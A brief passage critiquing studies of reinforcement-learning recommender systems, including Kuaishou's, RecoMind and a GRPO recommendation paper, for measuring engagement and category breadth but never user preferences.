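The papers on Kuaishou's retention system, Kuaishou's user-author model and RecoMind report time, visits, saves, revenue and followers, but no measurement of preferences. Ben Ayed and colleagues report that diversity metrics didn't change, and the RL variant that succeeded in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* raised the number of product categories that users saw and clicked on. These metrics measure breadth, and the number of categories would stay the same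 if a user swapped gardening videos for conspiracy videos.
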